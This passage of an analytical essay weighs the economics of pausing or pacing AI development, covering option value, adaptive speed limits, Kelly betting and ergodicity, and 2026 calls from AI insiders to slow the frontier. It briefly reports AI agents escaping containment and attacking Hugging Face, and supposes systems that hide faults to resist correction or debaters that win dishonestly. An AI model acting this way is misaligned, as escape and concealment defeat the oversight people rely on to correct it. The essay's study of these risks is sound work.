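Someone who thinks a pause has a 25% chance of settling the question and a 40% chance of never ending should oppose it, even if they also think the technology has a 20% chance of being terrible. Wolajacy expects investment to collapse during a pause, so would presumably put *q*, the chance that the pause never ends, high. Past moratoriums are the main evidence about *q*.

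How much value the delay loses matters just as much. If waiting halved the value of a good technology, from 10 to 5, releasing the technology late without knowing whether it was good would no longer be worthwhile. Waiting would then be worth 4*r*, and *r* would have to exceed 50% to justify waiting. People who emphasise the deaths that delay allows are in effect arguing that delay loses more than the tenth assumed in the example.

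### Two limits from economic theory

Caution can also be irreversible, a point the economists Charles Kolstad and Robert Pindyck developed in work on climate policy. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before we know exactly how much harm they do. But a country that replaces its power stations can't get the money back if the harm turns out to be small, so there is also a reason to wait. The two effects may cancel out. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, likewise notes that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents.

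A pause in AI development would itself cause irreversible losses. Researchers might emigrate, a rival country might take a permanent lead, and people would die whom the technology might have saved. Anyone who uses option value to argue for a pause has to show that these losses are smaller, or easier to reverse, than the harm from going ahead.

Economists have also found that better information in the future doesn't always justify more caution today. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product whose use may cause damage later, when scientists will know more about how harmful it is. The prospect of learning has two opposite effects. People can use a little more of the product now, because they will be able to respond better later. But how much they will have to cut back depends on what the scientists find, and people who dislike that uncertainty will want to protect themselves by using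 less now.

Which effect is stronger depends on the shape of the utility function *u*. Absolute risk aversion, −*u*″/*u*′, measures how much people dislike risk. Prudence, −*u*‴/*u*″, measures how much an uncertain future makes them want to save. Gollier and colleagues show that the prospect of learning leads to earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion:

−*u*‴/*u*″ > 2(−*u*″/*u*′).

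For the utility function *x*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), prudence is (γ + 1)/*x* and twice absolute risk aversion is 2γ/*x*, so the condition holds only when γ is below 1. Square-root utility (γ = 0.5) meets it, logarithmic utility (γ = 1) is exactly at the boundary, and the bounded scale 2*x*/(1 + *x*) fails it, although that scale was the least favourable of the three to the original 1-10-0 bet. A very risk-averse person may therefore refuse a gamble on superintelligence and still find the prospect of better science a reason to be less cautious now about a slower kind of harm.

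The condition matters most for damage that builds up gradually and that people can limit later by cutting back, such as pollution or perhaps job losses from AI, and much less for a single release that nobody can undo. Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, connect the two cases by treating the precautionary principle as a question of timing that depends on both irreversibility and the prospect of better information.

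### Why a faster technology may deserve slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied the idea to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses, some of the sectors that have adopted it won't be able to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

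Nobody knows at first whether such a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes people more confident that it isn't. In the paper's example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one will ever happen has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best plan is to let the sectors with the least potential for harm adopt the technology first and the others follow as confidence grows.

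Acemoglu and Lensman call this path "convex" because adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. The term refers to the adoption curve, not the payoff.

Surprisingly, they find that people should often adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Another is that fast growth makes the distant future so valuable that avoiding a permanent mistake matters much more than avoiding a few years' delay. If the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to a growth rate of 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years, compared with almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points.

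But faster growth doesn't delay every use. With the same numbers, their formula implies that the first sectors should adopt the faster technology after about nine years, compared with 18 for the slower one. So rapid progress is a reason to bring forward the safest uses and put off the most dangerous.

The decades of waiting depend heavily on the assumptions in the example. The waits are long partly because both technologies start out equally good, so switching early gains almost nothing, and partly because the danger takes so long to appear. If a disaster took five years to arrive on average instead of 20, full adoption of the slower-growing technology would take about 21 years instead of 43.

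Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too early, since they bear only part of the damage. They may also start with one of the most dangerous uses. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each sector according to the harm it could do to others, or barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

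They also assume that people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They made this assumption mainly for simplicity and say that early adoption could either add to the risk or help people learn.

### Learning from use

Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land, as Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value*. That is reasonable for a wilderness, because biologists can study it without building on it. But a developer may have to drill a well to find out whether there is oil.

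*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that the best rate of adoption depends on how people learn about harms. In its two-period model, AI brings a benefit *b* in each period and, if it is harmful, larger damage *d*. When people learn only from use, the chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. With what Gans calls "lab learning", the chance doesn't depend on how many people use AI.

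Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 3, the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first, and laboratory tests would find 80% of real dangers. The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period.

| How people learn | 25% chance of harm | 35% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| They don't | Full | None |
| From use, if they can reverse adoption | Full | Full |
| From use, if they can't | 78% | 46% |
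| In the lab, if they can reverse adoption | Full | None |
| In the lab, if they can't | None | None |

An optimist who would otherwise adopt AI everywhere should hold back a little if the choice is irreversible. A pessimist who would otherwise reject AI should try it, because a good result would justify using it later. If people can reverse adoption, they should accept a chance of harm of up to 49% in order to learn, compared with 33% if they learn nothing. (The general formula for the higher figure is (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*), where δ is the weight on the second period. The draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own calculation of the payoff gives a plus.)

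Gans thinks laboratory testing works well for drugs and buildings, which behave in use much as they do in tests. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once everyone uses it.

This is a strong argument for releasing ordinary AI products and watching what happens. Gans limits it to familiar harms, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and treats fears of catastrophe as mostly about a future kind of AI. He also suggests preparing for bad news by strengthening cybersecurity or funding other ways of building AI, so that people have something to switch to if the dominant one proves harmful.

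A small trial can sometimes combine the benefits of releasing now and waiting. Suppose the developer in the first example could release the technology to a tenth of its users and learn from them whether it is good or bad. If it is good, the developer gains 1 now and 8.1 from releasing the rest later. If it is bad, the developer loses only 3. The trial is worth 0.8 × 9.1 − 0.2 × 3 = 6.68, which is better than waiting unless waiting has more than a 91% chance of revealing whether the technology is good.

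But a trial works only if a small release does little harm. If releasing the technology to a tenth of users would cause the full loss of 30, the trial would be worth only 1.28, less than releasing it to everyone at once. An engineered virus or an AI that can copy itself might do as much damage after a small release as after a large one. A trial inside a company is no safer if the system can escape, as OpenAI's agents did.

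### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning from both use and the passage of time. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. Scaling up reveals more about the technology but risks locking in a dangerous one, while waiting delays the benefits. Some facts, such as a side effect that takes years to appear, may emerge only through both use and time.

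The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it gets a larger share of the gains or a smaller share of the harm. A regulator who knew exactly what the firm knew and wanted could tailor a rule to the firm. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a rule that works well even when the regulator lacks this knowledge.

The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology itself, given what it knows, and makes that the firm's maximum speed. It then updates the limit as evidence arrives, allowing more growth after good news. After bad news, it may pause growth by setting the limit to zero.

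This rule guarantees that society does at least as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly, and no other rule can guarantee more. The difficult case is a firm that goes more slowly than the limit allows, perhaps because it knows something the regulator doesn't or wants to keep its options open. Either way, the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, so anything that makes it hesitate is an even stronger reason for society to slow down.

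A government might also announce a strict rule and then drop it when circumstances change. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, only one of the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit, would never give the regulator a reason to replace it. A fixed-length ban lacks this advantage, since it would be too long if good news came early and too short if it came late.

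The mathematics doesn't answer the hardest practical questions. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept that people still have to decide how far companies should be allowed to scale up their AI, who should set that limit and how to enforce it. To enforce it, a regulator would have to measure how far a company had scaled up and be able to stop it from going further.

### The case for pacing in 2026

By mid-2026, many people building AI wanted something similar. On July 28, a group of employees at the leading companies published a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. The signatories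 were asking for an option, since Fortune (2026) describes them as wanting the means to slow AI down if that ever became necessary.

In September Amodei argued that the time had come to use it. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

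Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when some researchers first called for one, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He says current models provide a wealth of information about what can go wrong, and an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the danger.

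In his argument, a delay allows time for repairs as well as learning, and the repairs alone can justify it. In the example, releasing late without knowing whether the technology is good is worth 9 − 39*p*, where *p* is the chance that it is bad. That exceeds the 2 from releasing now once *p* falls below about 18%. So if safety work cut the risk from 20% to 17%, waiting would be worthwhile even without new information about whether the technology was good.

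Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei said companies could go on training models but should take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it.

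Leaders at other companies had already taken different positions on the July letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape it, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that he had talked to the White House about building tools that would preserve the government's option to slow AI down. On the day the letter appeared, Zuckerberg argued instead for giving everyone access to powerful AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories themselves accepted that slowing down alone was not viable for any company.

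The White House has given mixed signals. Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) links to a mid-September Guardian report on Vice President JD Vance's dismissal of AI regulation. But by November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was welcoming a White House accord on superintelligence that recommended a hotline with China for reporting incidents and steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

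In that second essay, Amodei proposed laws that would require companies to assess risks, undergo audits and admit outside evaluators. The laws would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian countries might build the technology first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He also objected to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it.

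That is a fair objection to any calculation that treats *p* as fixed, including the simple ones above. But it makes the bet depend on how careful the least careful developer is. Amodei also says that pacing could be coordinated without companies losing their commercial advantage, and a company near the front would benefit from a rule that kept its rivals behind it. He may still be right, but that incentive is a good reason for someone other than the companies to set the limits.

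### Building the brakes

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) gives the most careful account of restraint as an option. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He argues that safety work takes time, and that if there are realistic cases in which humanity survives only by slowing down, ruling out a slowdown means accepting that humanity won't survive those cases.

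He therefore wants people to start "building the brakes", so that they can stop if stronger evidence of danger appears. This is easier to justify than an immediate pause. Suppose the developer in the example can't release the technology until next period anyway, and there is only a 10% chance that the truth will emerge by then. That chance is too low to justify a deliberate delay. But the technology would be worth 1.2 if nobody could stop its release, and 1.8 with working brakes. The brakes are therefore worth building if they cost less than 0.6, even though people will probably never use them.

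It may be hard to build a reliable way to slow AI development. Carlsmith sees some hope because leading AI systems need huge numbers of specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers. But governments can't monitor researchers' ideas as easily as chips. As algorithms improve, developers can do more with any chips that escape control, so a pause may become harder to maintain the longer it lasts.

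Stopping is also simpler than deciding when to start again. Carlsmith calls the two tasks "red-lighting" and "green-lighting". To approve a new system, international inspectors might need to examine the methods behind it, and countries that distrust one another won't want to share them. An agreement that could only stop development would have a high *q*, because it would have no way to approve a safe system.

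Carlsmith also warns that restraint can make things worse. It may concentrate power in whichever institution controls AI, or let authoritarian governments catch up. A badly timed slowdown might provoke a backlash that makes later ones impossible. If knowledge and chips accumulate during a pause, society may face a sudden jump in AI's abilities when the pause ends. He still thinks we should try hard to make restraint possible. His worries are mostly about how governments would carry out restraint, so they count more heavily against a hurried global treaty than against developing ways to verify one.

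### What waiting has taught so far

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Koh and Sanguanmoo agree with Amodei that the call now looks premature. More powerful models have since done little serious harm, and people have learned a great deal by building them. Nobody could have studied how groups of capable agents misbehave if developers had stopped at GPT-4.

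This supports the view that people learn about AI mainly by making more of it. But the most important lesson of 2026 came from an attack on another company. If the next lesson comes the same way from a much more capable system, people may learn it too late to act on it.

Researchers have learned some useful lessons without powerful AI. In an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Geoffrey Irving described experiments that Beth Barnes had run at OpenAI years earlier. Several AI companies hope to supervise very capable systems by having AI models check or argue with one another. Barnes tested the idea on people, who debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She and her colleagues fixed several flaws, but then found one they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find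 the mistake.

The experiments revealed a problem long before it could do any harm, which is what supporters of slowing down hope for. But Irving says researchers still don't have a good solution, so we should be careful about assuming that a year or two will be enough to find one.

Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, also doubts that experiments on current models will show how superintelligence will behave. All of today's evidence comes from systems trained on tasks that people can still judge. He recalled a DeepMind model called Sparrow, which its developers had trained to answer factual questions without being racist. When they also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer replied that more capable models should be better at applying what they have learned to new situations. Irving agreed that they may be, but didn't think anyone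 should rely on that as much as the companies do.

He also suggests learning in advance from small experiments designed to imitate a problem that superintelligence would pose, and from mathematical models of how it might behave. If either approach works, people could learn about the danger before building superintelligence, and a slowdown would be much more useful.

In his *TIME* essay, Irving goes further and says we can't expect to settle the most basic disagreements about AI's future until it is too late to change course. He concludes that developers should pause now. Even a pause that won't reveal the truth, and so has an *r* close to zero, can be right if the risk is high enough. Waiting is wrong at that *r* in the example, where the technology has a 20% chance of being bad, but Irving puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50%. At that risk, releasing the technology now is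 worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10, so refusing to release it is better.

Irving can therefore justify starting a pause without expecting new information, but he needs a reason to end one. If the answers come too late, the only such reason would be that the technology had become safer. In the example, a late release becomes better than never releasing once the risk falls below about 23%, so safety work would have to cut his estimate by more than half, and people would need some way of knowing that it had. Irving says that nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified mathematical setting, that current methods for supervising AI would work on a superintelligence.

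## Whether humanity faces one gamble or a series

Bostrom's calculations assume that people launch superintelligence once. Taleb and colleagues assume that anyone who accepts one small risk of ruin will accept more, until ruin is almost certain. Two people who agree on the size of a risk and the value of the prize can therefore disagree about whether the bet is worth taking if one expects humanity to make a single bet and the other expects a series.

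### How repetition can reverse a verdict

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* reports that the colleague refused, but said he would happily take 100 such bets. His chance of losing money over 100 tosses would have been less than one in 2,000. Samuelson thought the series was no safer than a single toss, because it added a small chance of losing far more, up to $10,000.

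The amounts won or lost in that bet don't depend on earlier tosses. Repetition works differently when each gamble multiplies what people already have. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), the physicist Ole Peters describes a coin toss that adds 50% to a player's wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails. The average result is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round.

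But a player who gets one head and one tail has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original stake. Heads and tails come up about equally often in the long run, so a single player's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.95). If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,150, but the median player has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few enormous winners pull up the average.

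Mathematicians call a quantity ergodic if its average over time for one player equals its average over all possible outcomes. The winnings per toss in Samuelson's bet are ergodic, since one person tossing for years and a crowd tossing once each will both average about $50 a toss. Wealth in Peters's game is non-ergodic, because the crowd's average grows while almost every player goes broke.

Players can escape this by pooling their money. If three players did so after every round, their wealth would grow by about 1.6% a round in the long run. A lone player can do better by betting less. Someone who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each time has 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125 times as much after a head and a tail, so their wealth grows by about 0.6% a round. Humanity has nobody to pool with, so it can only limit the size of its bet.

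### The Kelly criterion

In 1956 the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly worked out what share of their wealth gamblers should stake to make it grow fastest in the long run. If a bet pays even money and wins with probability *p*, someone who stakes a share *f* has an average growth rate of

*p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*),

which is highest when *f* = 2*p* − 1.

Scott Alexander's blog post *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) describes a slightly psychic gambler who can bet once a day on a double-or-nothing coin toss and guesses right 75% of the time. Under Kelly's formula, the gambler should stake half of their wealth each day. The table shows the results over ten days. Typical wealth is what the gambler would have if their wealth grew steadily at its long-run rate.

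| Share staked each day | Average wealth | Typical wealth | Chance of having nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times the start | 1.6 times | 0% |
| 50% | 9.3 times | 3.7 times | 0% |
| 75% | 24 times | 2.1 times | 0% |
| 90% | 41 times | 0.4 times | 0% |
| 100% | 58 times | Nothing | 94.4% |

Staking everything gives the highest average outcome only because of a 5.6% chance of ending with 1,024 times the starting sum. A gambler who holds back a tenth of their money on every bet will still almost certainly lose money in the long run, even though the odds are excellent.

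Alexander thinks science and technology are excellent bets too. Leaded petrol, thalidomide and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer all turned out badly, but society mostly recovered. He argues that a technology that could destroy the world is different, because pursuing it stakes everything. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, a few people may die in accidents while everyone else lives in abundance. With ten technologies like AI at the same odds, humanity would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving.

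He chose the 50% figure as an illustration, and he doesn't conclude that nobody should ever build such a technology. He accepts that even the first vaccination had a tiny chance of creating a deadly new disease, and that a world that never tried to build AI would be "pretty depressing".

### Aaronson's case for going on

Alexander was replying to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI. In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson argues that the anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and 1980s, who were certain they were saving the world, kept it dependent on fossil fuels and so helped cause today's climate crisis. He adds that ChatGPT already had 100 million users and, as far as he knew, had killed nobody.

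Aaronson says he might accept up to a 2% chance of existential catastrophe if everyone could then learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He calls this limit his "Faust parameter". By the formula *G*/(*G* + *L*), a 2% limit implies that the catastrophe would be 49 times as bad as the answers would be good. People could make this bargain only once, since they would then have all the answers. If they instead accepted ten separate risks of 2%, they would face a total risk of about 18%.

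In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Scott Aaronson estimates about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it will play a central part in saving humanity. He puts the risk of catastrophe this century from all causes much higher. When others called for a pause in 2023, he wrote in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* that he could imagine GPT-5 leading to the world's rescue as easily as to its end.

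Aaronson and Alexander disagree less than this suggests. Alexander agrees with Aaronson about nuclear power, where a few more accidents would have left plenty of people to learn from them. For the same reason, the history of nuclear power is little guide to a technology whose first serious accident might leave nobody to learn from it. Aaronson's better argument is that holding back is also a gamble, because other dangers remain.

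He has since become much more worried. In a September 2026 post in his blog's *Archive for the ‘The Fate of Humanity’ Category*, he writes that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge civilisation would face and he himself was wrong. He says the warning signs people once agreed to wait for, such as AI agents breaking out of containment, have now appeared, but he doesn't give a new Faust parameter.

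### The dispute over ergodicity economics

Peters thinks economists make a basic mistake by averaging over possible outcomes when they should average over time. In his view, they treat a gambler as if he could share the winnings of his copies in parallel universes. Since Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility in 1738, economists have said that people refuse bets like the 50/40 coin because they dislike risk. Peters's simpler explanation is that people want their wealth to grow over time. The two approaches give the same answer for this coin, because average logarithmic utility also falls by about 0.05 a round.

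Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility needs neither ergodicity nor parallel universes. It weights each possible outcome, and a person can use it for a choice they will make only once. They are right, and this matters a great deal for extinction, because a one-time gamble has no long-run growth rate to maximise.

They also give an example in which maximising growth leads to an absurd choice. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. The first is certain to destroy 99.9% of their money every round, leaving less than a cent. The second multiplies their money by ten each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing it by a number with 200,000 zeros. The second process has a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million, but someone maximising growth would choose the first,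 because the small chance of a nearly total loss outweighs the likely gains.

Samuelson (2011), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, a reprint of a 1971 paper, objected that Kelly's rule maximises expected utility only for people with logarithmic utility, and that people with other preferences should bet differently. He accepted that, over enough rounds, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone who bets another way. But the remaining cases may involve gains or losses large enough to matter more. An Astral Codex Ten reader pointed out that a gambler with truly linear utility should stake everything every day, however likely that is to end in ruin.

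In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, the economist William Ziemba (2016) accepts these points but defends Kelly's rule as a practical guide. He describes a simulation in which 1,000 gamblers each started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, with an average profit of 14% on the amount staked. The median Kelly bettor finished with about $17,000, but the unluckiest finished with $18. Betting half as much cut the median to about $8,000 and raised the worst result to $145. Even 700 favourable bets can therefore be too few to protect a Kelly bettor from heavy losses, and humanity is unlikely to get that many attempts at superintelligence.

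### What gamblers do in experiments

Peters's theory also predicts how people behave. If they want their wealth to grow as fast as possible, they should mostly ignore risk when gambles add or subtract fixed sums, and be much more careful when gambles multiply their wealth by some factor. Their risk aversion coefficient γ should rise from 0 (linear utility) in the first case to 1 (logarithmic utility) in the second.

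*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) reports a Copenhagen experiment that tested this on 18 people. The researchers gave each participant about $155 on each of two days. Participants first watched how abstract images changed their money. On one day each image added or subtracted a fixed sum, and on the other it multiplied their money by a fixed factor. Participants then made 312 choices a day between pairs of gambles built from those images. At the end of each day, the researchers applied ten of the chosen gambles to the money.

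All 18 participants were more cautious on the day when the images multiplied their money. Their average γ rose by 1.0, as Peters's theory predicts. But Doctor and colleagues objected that the participants would receive only the final total, so the researchers shouldn't have analysed each choice as if it paid out immediately. Multiplied sums are also harder to work out mentally, which might have made people more careful. In a related experiment, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues found the same shift only when people had to decide quickly (*The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, 2022).

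A larger replication answers some of these criticisms. In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) preregistered their study and tested 58 people, who could see their wealth change after every choice. All 58 were more cautious when gambles multiplied their wealth, and the group's estimated γ rose from about 0.1 to 1.06. People who were cautious in one session also tended to be cautious in the other, so personality still played a part. Peters co-wrote the paper, and no independent team has repeated the result yet.

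These experiments are good evidence that people adjust to the kind of gamble they face, but the experiments can't show how anyone should treat extinction. The participants could lose only the few hundred dollars that the researchers had given them.

### Why extinction doesn't fit Kelly's rule

Kelly's rule protects gamblers by limiting how much they bet. Ziemba notes that a Kelly bettor can never go bankrupt if money is infinitely divisible, because they always keep some back. This protection isn't available for a bet on a superintelligence that might be able to kill everyone, because people can't stake only part of humanity's survival.

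Another of Alexander's readers objected that AI research is divisible into many projects, such as the chess program Stockfish, ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion. On this view, researchers following Kelly's rule would start small and make bigger bets if the results were good. That approach is sensible when people could survive a project's failure, but it no longer helps once a single system could kill everyone, because dividing the work into steps doesn't make the final loss any smaller.

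Kelly's rule also treats extinction as an infinite loss, because logarithmic utility has no lower bound. Under the rule, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is therefore as bad as a 50% chance, so it offers no basis for choosing between speed and restraint if both carry some risk of extinction.

If we instead give extinction a finite score, the highest acceptable risk depends on the score we choose. In the 1-10-0 bet under logarithmic utility, the limit is 33% if we count extinction as equal to losing 99% of everything, and 14% if we count it as equal to losing all but a millionth. Kelly's rule gives no reason to choose one score over the other.

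Alexander's warning about repeated bets doesn't depend on Kelly's mathematics, though. Suppose people who win the 1-10-0 bet can gamble again for a world worth 100, and then for one worth 1,000, risking extinction each time. The table shows the highest risk they should accept if they judge each gamble separately.

| Utility scale | From 1 to 10 | From 10 to 100 | From 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
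| Linear | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Square root | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Bounded, 2*x*/(1 + *x*) | 45% | 8% | 0.9% |

If each gamble carries a 40% risk, people with linear or square-root utility will keep gambling, even though humanity has only a 0.6% chance of surviving ten rounds. People who use the bounded scale will take the first gamble and can consistently refuse a second, because by then they have little left to gain and a great deal to lose.

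### A last gamble or the next of many

Some supporters of speed see superintelligence as the last such gamble humanity would need to take. If a safe superintelligence could prevent later catastrophes, humanity would run the risk of building it only once, whereas holding back would leave people facing other dangers every year. Accepting a single 10% risk to remove a yearly risk of 0.1% would improve humanity's chance of surviving any period longer than about 105 years. On this view, holding back is the repeated bet, which reverses Alexander's argument.

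Bostrom describes the opposite possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent a technology.

Bostrom's main example is an imagined world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of metal, some glass and a source of electricity. Real bombs need uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce, but physicists couldn't have known this before they studied the atom. Bostrom thinks it is mostly luck that humanity has avoided "black balls", his term for technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them.

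Superintelligence might itself destroy civilisation, but it would also change the risk from every later invention. It could help people recognise dangerous inventions or defend against them, or it could just help them invent faster. AI has already sped up mathematics, with Aaronson reporting in September 2026 that long-standing open problems were "falling by the day". Launching superintelligence would end the series of gambles only if it made later inventions safe, which requires much more than surviving the launch.

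### What would show which description fits AI

Whether humanity faces one gamble or a series depends first on whether one success would stop others from taking the same risk. If one developer were years ahead and its system could prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one, building superintelligence would look like a single gamble. At present the leading developers are only months apart, so several may launch their own systems and then replace them with more powerful ones. Anyone who defends a large risk by saying that people need to take it only once should explain what would stop the next developer from taking it.

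The time available matters too. *my ai vibes are shifting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says it is credible that AI is a game people get to play only once. It describes a game that lasts 1,000 years and involves many choices as much less worrying than one that lasts ten. If the game lasts ten years, the post says, people should stop building AI now. A long game would give people time to notice and correct their mistakes. The post estimates that the game will last only about six years.

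So far, AI development has resembled a series of gambles with small stakes. The attack on Hugging Face did some damage, but everyone could still study what had gone wrong. If failures keep getting worse gradually, people will have some warning before one becomes fatal. But people can learn very little about the last and largest gamble from a capable system's good record if the system can hide its faults until it is strong enough to resist correction.

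The total risk also depends on whether the individual risks have a common cause. Suppose ten developers each launch a superintelligence with a 10% risk of killing everyone. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one launch is fatal is about 65%. But the 10% might reflect doubt about a single fact, such as whether current training methods can make any superintelligence safe. If the methods either always work or always fail, the total risk is only 10%, and surviving the first launch shows that the other nine are safe.

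Alexander's 1 in 1,024 likewise assumes that the ten gambles are independent. Researchers could test this by finding out why a safety method works and whether the same reason applies to other developers' systems and to more capable ones. If the method had to change with each new model, that would suggest that the risks are separate and the total risk is therefore much higher.

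## How much catastrophe risk a better future can justify

Even if humanity gambles on superintelligence only once, people have to decide how much risk the potential benefits justify. In the 1-10-0 bet, the acceptable-risk threshold ranged from 45% to 90% across utility scales that we chose for convenience. Some economists have tried to improve on such arbitrary scales by starting from what people will pay to stay alive. Much of this work builds on *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), a paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones that appeared in a journal in 2024 after circulating as a draft. It examines when people should press on with a technology that could make them enormously rich or kill them all.

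### When to switch the AI off

Jones first imagines an AI that people can run for as long as they like. Each year it runs, it makes everyone 10% richer but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Once people switch it off, they keep their new level of consumption for ever.

To compare the gain with the risk, he uses a standard American estimate that a 40-year-old's life is worth about $10 million. Over 40 remaining years, that comes to $250,000 a year, or roughly six times what an average American consumes. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% the AI adds, so people should run it.

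They shouldn't run it for ever, because another 10% matters less to people who are already rich, and they have more to lose by dying. The best time to stop is when

*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*,

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is the annual risk. Here *g*/*δ* is 10, so people should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six.

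How long that takes depends on the risk aversion coefficient γ. Under logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the value of life rises so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years. They would be 55 times richer if they survived, but the total risk of extinction would be 33%. If γ is 2, *v* is 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of 4%.

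If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the danger from running the AI for a year is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and the AI still adds only 10%. People should therefore never switch it on, for any of these values of γ. Under logarithmic utility, the extra percentage point cuts the best running time from 40 years to zero. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the model is useful for seeing what matters, but we can't use it to decide how long to run the AI.

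It also implies that rich and poor people should accept different levels of risk. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 13 years of consumption to someone who consumes twice the American average, but only 2.5 to someone who consumes half of it. At a 1% annual risk, the richer person should not run the AI at all, while the poorer one should run it for about 11 years and accept an 11% risk of extinction. This assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If most of the gains went to shareholders, the poor would face the same risk for a much smaller benefit.

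A few powerful people may decide for everyone how much risk to take. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, suggests that political leaders and the heads of AI companies are unusually willing to take existential risks. Many of them are very rich, so by Jones's reasoning they should be among the most cautious.

### What infinite wealth is worth

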